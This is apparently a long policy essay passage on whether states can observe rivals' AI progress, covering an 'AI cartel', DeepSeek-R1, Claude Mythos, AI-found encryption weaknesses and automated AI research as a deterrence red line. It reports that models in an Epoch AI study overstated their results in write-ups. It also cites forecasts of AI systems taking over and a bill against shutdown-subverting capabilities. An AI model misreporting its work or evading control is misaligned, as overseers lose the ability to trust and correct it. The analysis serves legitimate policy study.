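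Vaynman and Volpe want to change this by making military AI distinguishable. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products and help with the costs, while outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. The editors call the idea powerful and say it turns a technical problem that may be unsolvable into a difficult political one.

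Reliable marks on AI agents could help with some dangers. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network, its mark might help Beijing tell a commercial accident from a military operation. Governments that feared war by misunderstanding would have some reason to keep such marks accurate.

The cartel would be much less useful against a secret bid for decisive AI. A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a system without one could still be military. The count of Soviet missiles at sea in 1962 had the same weakness. Separate hardware would help only if civilian chips were poor at military work. At present, a general model trained on ordinary commercial chips could both write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack.

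The most worrying system might be civilian when it first appeared. A company could build an AI that improved its own successors and truthfully call it a research tool, and the cartel's rules would class it as civilian. Its rivals would still fear what it could become, because the classification would not limit that.

The cartel's power over China would also depend on who makes the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the most advanced chips depend on very few firms: TSMC in Taiwan, three makers of fast memory, and a single Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. A cartel that included these firms could seriously harm anyone it excluded. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which appears to run on Nvidia chips, would be vulnerable to that pressure. Huawei's site at Horinger would be less vulnerable because it already runs on Chinese-designed chips.

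## DeepSeek-R1, Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings: advances outsiders learned of late

Satellites help analysts estimate how much compute a rival has, but not how good its models are. Outsiders usually learn that from the developer. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials and companies. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models they had not released had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In both 2026 cases, China had to rely on what American companies chose to announce.

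The US government was in a better position in 1962. It took the U-2 photographs itself, without Soviet permission, and could show them to other governments without revealing anything dangerous.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason through a problem step by step before answering. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold's critique of MAIM, reports that R1 cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and security publication, which wrote that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations, along with many leading AI developers, "professed to have been surprised". The publication inferred that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

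That inference is plausible, but an official who had ignored a warning would also have reason to claim to be surprised. DeepSeek had also publicly released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the model it was built on in December, so American officials could have foreseen much of this without spies.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could test what the model could do. In that respect the evidence was better than the photographs of 1962, which most people needed American experts to interpret. But it came only after the work was finished, and it did not show how many chips DeepSeek had or what it was building next. A government that wanted to stop R1 would have been too late, because copies were already on computers around the world.

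### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was a closed model, so outsiders could not test it in the same way. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, describes reports that Mythos could find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks. Anthropic reportedly gave access only to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security specialists.

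In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China privately feared the model because it had no access to it. The following month, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen cited the models' capabilities and did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Whether his ministry had known about Mythos before April is not public.

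Anthropic would have struggled to prove the model's abilities to a sceptical government even if it had wanted to. The clearest proof would have been a list of the flaws Mythos had found, but most of them were still unrepaired or awaiting disclosure, and publishing them would have shown attackers where to strike. Adlai Stevenson, by contrast, could show the Security Council a photograph of a missile site without helping anyone launch an attack.

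Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos helped revive official talks on AI between the United States and China, which had lapsed after one meeting in May 2024. The timing fits, since an American official announced on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda for the next summit. But American officials had another reason to want talks, because Chinese models were catching up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put them six to twelve months behind Mythos, and Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months.

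Most such estimates compare models that outsiders can test. If the leading company keeps its best model private for four months and its rivals release theirs immediately, a measured gap of seven months is really eleven. Rivals can hold models back too, so the measured gap could also be too large.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies said these weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

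The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The table combines their statement with reporting on the days before it from *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

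| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Each company found weaknesses and reported them | The US government |
| Undisclosed, by 3 December | American officials told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels | British officials |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to new encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies | The public, without the names of the companies or algorithms |
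| 3 December | The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in use | The public, still without names |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves | The public, without the algorithms, methods or dates |

Even experts struggled to make sense of these warnings. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different result, a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA did not say whether its warning concerned the same attack. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that any system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common kinds, might be affected. Asked whether RSA-2048 had been broken, he answered that there were worse things than that, and later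 deleted the reply. Bitcoin plunged. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the companies' disclosure on 6 December, working from the published statement. That date shows only when the Chinese public could read about it. Chinese intelligence may have known earlier, and Chinese researchers may have found the same weaknesses themselves. The two companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report in which researchers in China and Finland credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum technologies, 25 of them critical. These were separate from the American findings, but researchers were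 already using Chinese models for similar work.

A rival would worry most about the period before 2 December. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later, and Chinese officials have good reason to suspect the United States of doing the same. From the day the companies made their private reports, the American government knew that some encryption was weaker than other governments believed. There is no public evidence that it exploited the weaknesses, or that doing so was practical. But China could not rule it out, because satellite photographs cannot show whether a government is reading stolen messages.

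Ollie Whitehouse, Britain's chief technology officer for cyber security, could vouch for the discovery because an ally had told his agency about it. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA. In 1962 other governments could look at the evidence themselves.

### Arnold's case against relying on observation

MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's progress in time to act on it. Arnold doubts that they can, partly because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as the chips and data centres that are easiest to count. Arnold's main example is R1, but R1 did not clearly surpass the best American models, so it is better evidence that a rival can catch up cheaply than that one can pull ahead unseen. The cryptography findings are a better example of pulling ahead unseen, because nobody could have inferred them from the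 size of either company's data centres.

Arnold also fears that AI will advance in spurts, perhaps so quickly that a breakthrough is complete before a rival has identified it. A government that suspected a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which would give both a reason to strike first. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing the blockade. In the fastest scenarios, which Arnold takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

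Arnold adds that the work is spread over many organisations. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe. The original MAIM paper suggests that AI tools could help verify what rivals are doing once development becomes less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist and might arrive too late. The number of labs may be less of an obstacle than Arnold implies, since most are not close to the lead. The two companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses were already among the most closely watched in the world.

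Spying itself could make matters worse. A U-2 could only photograph missiles, but a spy inside an AI company's network might copy the model. The victim could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to monitor its progress or steal the model, and would have good reason to assume theft. Each side would therefore become more secretive. Arnold also expects disinformation, since a state that feared sabotage would want to look further behind than it was.

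### What poor security lets a rival see

Arnold concedes that security at Western AI companies is "shockingly lax", which is part of a good reply to much of this. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thought in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop capable state hackers from stealing their work. A rival with that kind of access could read test results, training plans and internal messages instead of guessing from cooling fans, and might know more about an American model than the American government did.

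A state that can steal and copy its rival's best model could also be less tempted to attack, because it has less reason to fear that the rival's lead will become permanent. It would still need enough compute to run and improve the model.

But China can see more of American progress than the United States can see of China's. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but these reveal little about any the companies have not released. If China could see American progress clearly and the United States could not see China's, the United States would be more likely than China to raise a false alarm.

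It may also be getting harder for outsiders to learn of such advances. After finding the cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the results and tightened security around their most capable models. They had strong reasons to, but security against theft also prevents a nervous rival from checking that nothing alarming is happening.

Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, as both companies did here, so even a spy with excellent access would learn no sooner than they did. A leader who relied on stolen documents would also find it hard to persuade allies without exposing the source. In 1962 the United States could make its public case with the photographs, without mentioning its spy, Penkovsky.

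### Kreps's case for a faster race

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that uncertainty is the danger but concludes that a faster race would shorten the riskiest period, provided that the race was also more open. She thinks that period is the long stretch before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals are able or willing to do. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including the one over Cuba. Kreps assumes that governments could see published test results, the amount of compute used and other signs of capability, even if developers kept their designs secret. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react and so avoid misunderstandings.

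Kreps's argument depends on both speed and openness, and the three advances suggest that openness is scarcest where it would matter most. DeepSeek gave away a model that was useful but not very threatening. Anthropic announced Mythos but restricted it, and the two companies kept nearly everything about the cryptographic weaknesses to themselves. Kreps acknowledges part of this problem when she describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

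Speed could also raise the danger in each month of the race. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the monthly chance of a disastrous misreading is h and the ambiguous period lasts T months. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>.

With h at 1%, the chance is about 84% over fifteen years of ambiguity and about 30% over three. But if the faster race raises h to 5%, because leaders have less time to check what they see, the three-year chance rises to about 84%. Brundage thinks haste raises the risk because companies and countries that are racing cut corners on safety and security. He also expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period is already short and there is less to gain by shortening it.

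Cuba is also an awkward precedent for Kreps because the confrontation began when the ambiguity about the missiles ended. Kennedy issued warnings while the CIA was unsure, but had to act once he had photographs. More openness would calm leaders who were suspicious of a harmless programme, but it would give them a firmer reason to attack one that really was close to decisive AI.

### How often a warning would be wrong

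Suppose that 5% of the programmes a government suspects are truly close to decisive AI. A warning sign, such as a sudden purchase of chips, appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected programmes (an unrealistic number that keeps the arithmetic simple), 50 are truly close, and 45 of them show the sign. So do 95 of the 950 others. The chance that a programme showing the sign is truly close is therefore

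45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

The sign looks reliable, but false alarms outnumber true ones by about two to one because harmless programmes are so much more common.

A warning that is probably false can still change a decision. Under the earlier decision rule, with a 40% chance of stopping the rival, a leader without a warning should act only if the feared loss is more than 50 times the harm from acting. After the warning, about eight times is enough.

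A second, independent sign of equal accuracy would raise the chance to about 81%. But signs of AI progress are often not independent. A large chip order, a new substation and a burst of hiring may all come from the same decision to build a commercial cloud service, which is close to Arnold's example of a false alarm. The second and third signs would then raise confidence but provide little new information.

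To reach 90% with a single sign, the government would need one that appeared in only about 0.5% of harmless programmes. The photographs of San Cristóbal were close to that standard, because very little else looks like a medium-range missile on a trailer. Nobody has seen a country on the verge of decisive AI, so nobody can measure how often a warning sign appears in true cases. The 5% is also a guess. If it were 20%, the same warning would raise the chance to about 69%, and two governments with identical evidence could reasonably disagree about whether to believe it.

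### The Chinese ship

The United States nearly acted on a false alarm in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that September that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

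One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgment about what might have followed, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

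The alarm concerned nuclear parts, which are much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model. A boarding party could have opened the hold and looked. A government that suspected a Chinese data centre would have no such check, and its evidence would probably be intercepted messages, purchase records and large numbers of images, the sort of material that analysts now give to AI systems to sort. The AI tools meant to help states watch each other could therefore produce more false alarms if used carelessly.

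Kreps expected invented answers from AI models to become rarer, but warned that they could still cause escalation if people trusted them and let them build up over several steps of a decision. In this case, a chatbot's mistake went into an analyst's report, the report went out across the military, and commanders had planes in the air before anyone checked the claim's source.

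## Automated AI research as a proposed red line

Governments tend to learn of a rival's AI advances late, and often from the rival itself, so it would help them to choose one event in advance to watch for. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish from the research that people already do with AI's help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis for a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Hendrycks's example of a "fleet of thousands of AIs" doing AI research entirely without people. Hendrycks expected this to take months, long enough for a rival to detect and disrupt it.

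### The case for the line

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months, like the one that probably separates American and Chinese AI, to become decisive. A red line against it would also stay useful longer than a limit on compute. A compute limit loses its meaning as training methods improve, whereas this line depends on who does the research, regardless of how many chips it takes.

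The red line would also ban relatively little, which partly answers the dual-use problem. A rival could keep using advanced AI in its hospitals, banks and factories as long as people still ran its AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja want to attach threats of sabotage to recursion in particular, so that even a state determined to build superintelligence would have a reason to choose less risky methods.

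Third countries might also accept a recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, as grounds for action. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this could produce something that nobody controls, which would endanger the responsible state's allies as well as its enemies. Robert Johnson could find no comparable grounds for attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964.

The obvious weakness of this red line is that it is unclear exactly what would cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that rely on undefined words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO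 country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

These examples are less helpful than they look. A state could cross this line by starting a recursion and reasonably hope that nobody noticed, whereas everyone would know if the power grid failed or a jet crossed a border, and only the response would be in doubt. The legal example depends on courts to decide after the fact what was reasonable, and the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

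Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks fail to establish where the line is, a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. But they also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. Both claims may be true, though probably not of the same attack. An anonymous attack might make AI research seem riskier in general, but a company that lost a week's training to a mysterious fault would not learn which activity to stop. Kennedy, by contrast, announced the 1962 blockade on television and said what would end it.

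### Too late and too gradual

Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and it must be possible to communicate clearly. He doubts that recursion meets these conditions.

Abecassis first objects that the line comes too late. Waiting until a rival deploys AI systems capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Those systems might write ordinary software one month and soon afterwards develop a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The threatened state would have to notice the change and respond more quickly and accurately than he thinks is practically possible.

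He also expects progress towards the line to be smooth. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, which invites salami tactics. Delaney describes a similar problem with computing power, in which a state could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs without ever making a jump that prompted its rival to act.

A simple model shows when these objections matter most. Suppose that AI does its share of the research in almost no time. Let h be the human work that remains and c the time spent waiting for experiments to run on chips, both as fractions of the time a project used to take. Research then speeds up by a factor of

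1 ÷ (h + c).

If experiments still take a fifth of the original research time and human work takes another tenth, research runs 3.3 times as fast as before. Removing the human work raises this only to five times, so full automation would be a further incremental gain and a poor reason to risk a war. If experiments take only 1% of the original time, research runs nine times as fast with the same amount of human work and a hundred times as fast without it. Full automation would then make a dramatic difference, but a state that stopped just short of it would already be doing research at nine times its old speed. It could keep a few people to approve each step and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

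Late detection costs more as research speeds up. If a state's research runs S times as fast as before and its rival's stays at the old pace, then over d months it gains

(S − 1) × d

months of progress on the rival. Three months unnoticed at twice the old speed are worth three months. At nine times the old speed they are worth two years.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Even if that proved wrong, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce earlier lines. But when they explain why a recursion is so dangerous, they say a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting research at machine speed. Delaney points out that a recursion has to be fast enough to be worth stopping but slow enough to stop, and he thinks one lasting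 months to years would meet both conditions. He adds that China might misjudge even a slow recursion, because many influential people there doubt that the kind of AI behind today's chatbots will lead to superintelligence.

Moving the line back would give more warning, but Abecassis sees difficulties with that as well. Developers can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming in general will usually be better at AI research too. They can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its initial training by giving it better tools or another kind of training, so a model that tested below the line in spring might test above it in autumn.

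Abecassis's most damaging objection is that it is circular to hope threats of sabotage will lead to inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, but he thinks this would be blackmail on an unprecedented scale.

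Abecassis would prefer much earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Satellites can help monitor data centres, but drawing the line earlier gives up the main attraction of recursion as a line, which was that it left most uses of AI unrestricted. He accepts that his alternative would delay some of AI's benefits.

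### The acceleration at Anthropic

AI did a growing share of AI research during 2026, so the year is a partial test of whether outsiders would notice a rival approaching the red line.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says the company has not yet reached that point. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code does not necessarily mean better models.

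METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

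| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster has the score risen since October 2025 than before? | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if analysts make other reasonable choices? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if they include models from all developers? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, a guess |

Advice to a government would differ greatly between the two ends of this range. Each year, Anthropic would gain about five weeks on a rival that had not sped up if it moved at 1.1 times the old pace, and nearly two years if it moved at 2.9 times. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers had to take part of the conclusion on trust.

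Public information gave a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. He thinks scores for unreleased models rule that out. About six weeks before his article, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

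The cause is also in dispute. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from what succeeds. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that doubling, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports some caution about the earlier acceleration too, because one of its four measures, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

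If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is a one-off gain and is little evidence of recursion. METR attributes the doubling to AI based on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see, so a foreign analyst would have had trouble deciding between the two explanations.

### A company's own trigger

Anthropic had already set itself a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to extra compute or other resources.

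This threshold is more precise than anything governments have proposed, and people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its early November filing for a public share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times is so close to the threshold of 2 that the dispute is unsurprising. Any threshold on a smooth curve will produce a period when honest observers disagree, and two hostile governments would have much more at stake in the answer.

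### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has proposed a measure that might play the part that enrichment levels played in Iran. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by giving a probability to each possible next word or fragment. Its loss is the average, over many fragments, of

−log(the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next).

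In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of loss, a measure that falls as a model's predictions improve. He suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal as a promise by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

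*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely text fragments the model was in effect choosing between shrank by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

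An analyst who took this break as the start of automated research could easily be wrong. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the sudden improvement came mostly from delayed human work. gw does not claim to have proved this, but it explains the break at least as well as automated research does, and it fits the date.

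The measurement may also be wrong. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test used a small amount of text.

Even an accurate loss figure leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the wait to invent better training methods. Iran behaved similarly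 when it kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20% below Netanyahu's line and installed more centrifuges.

Two broader indices of ability did not show the break that appeared in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain the difference, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. A government would have seen a sharp acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 if it relied on loss, but not if it relied on the indices.

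### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, and the lab's internal index of ability had risen steadily, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the code changes. But on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

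The two accounts may be compatible. The article uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* explicitly excludes that kind of assistance from its red line, and Anthropic reserves the term for full autonomy. A Chinese official who read only the headline might conclude that an American company had announced it was crossing the line. A rival that was actually crossing it could use the same loose terminology to pass its work off as assistance.

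A false alarm about the same lab had already circulated in China. On 13 September, *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, repeated a market rumour that DeepMind was close to recursive self-improvement, which Google had not confirmed. The rumour seemed more credible because Anthropic and OpenAI were then calling for slower progress, and Anthropic's chief executive had written that recursive self-improvement was beginning to appear across the industry.

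### What the models could do

Direct tests of research ability also gave mixed results that autumn. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The study also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

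In a harder test the same month, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though it was not new to them.

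The models in Epoch AI's study did badly when they had to come up with a research idea themselves, rather than choose good experiments for a given question. A fully automated laboratory would need both abilities. It would also need to report its results honestly, or its mistakes would accumulate from one generation of models to the next. This evidence suggests that no company had crossed the line by October 2026, but with a doubling every three months, that may not stay true for long.

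METR's evaluators had their own trouble measuring these abilities. The full title of their November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they are "getting harder to measure".

### When an outsider would have raised the alarm

The changes of 2026 all began well before outsiders could read about them.

| Change | When it began | When outsiders could read about it |
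|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | An estimate in late September 2026, METR's assessment on 5 November |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 |
| A model matching the best human attempts in *TasteVal* | About June 2026 | October 2026 |

The June date is extrapolated from Opus 5.5, which appeared in September and was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempts. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model that only equaled those attempts would have come three to four months earlier.

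A nervous government might have raised the alarm on 13 September because of a rumour. A government that waited for independent measurement would have raised it on 5 November, when METR published its assessment. That date is the most defensible, because METR had seen internal data and judged that AI was the main cause of the speedup. By then Anthropic had been moving at the faster pace for thirteen months. At 1.9 times its old speed, it would have gained almost a year on a rival that had not sped up. A government that applied the red line as written, and waited for research done without people, would still not have raised the alarm by early December.

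Forecasters who read METR's assessment disagreed about how much time remained. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A government that waits another thirteen months for good evidence will act too late if Christiano is right, but if Patel is right, acting now may start a war over a process that still has years to run.

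These dates also depended on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic gave METR access, and OpenAI chose to publish its loss curve. A state preparing to cross the red line would have strong reasons to refuse such access and withhold such data.

### A trigger written into law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to put an earlier trigger into American law with a bill, introduced in September 2026, that would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. Offenders could face up to 20 years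 in prison.

The wording on easy modification addresses one of Abecassis's objections, because a developer could not escape the ban by stopping a model just short of the threshold and improving it later. But someone would have to decide what counts as easy, and even developers often don't know how much better a finished model can become.

The precursor traits are meant to keep the red line from coming too late, but they make it come too early. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, and that the bill would therefore punish current AI for what future systems might do. The sponsors could reply that a precursor is supposed to appear before the danger does. Still, a trigger that existing products have already set off can't show when the danger has become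 urgent. The UN Security Council's 2006 demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment had the same defect, since Iran was already enriching.

Vague terms are less of a problem in a domestic law than in a threat between rivals. The bill would create a federal agency to monitor advanced models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The agency could examine a model before deciding, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and had set clear rules, so developers would not have to guess what was allowed in the meantime.

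Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, Beijing would be somewhat reassured about American companies, but only as far as it could verify that Washington enforced the law on them and on itself. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would bring American law close to the line that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed, but it would raise the same difficulty of deciding when AI assistance with research becomes automation.

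### Whether crossing the line would be decisive

All of this assumes that a recursion would produce an advantage worth risking a war to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two sizes of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most kinds of conflict, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat those weapons too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a working missile defence.

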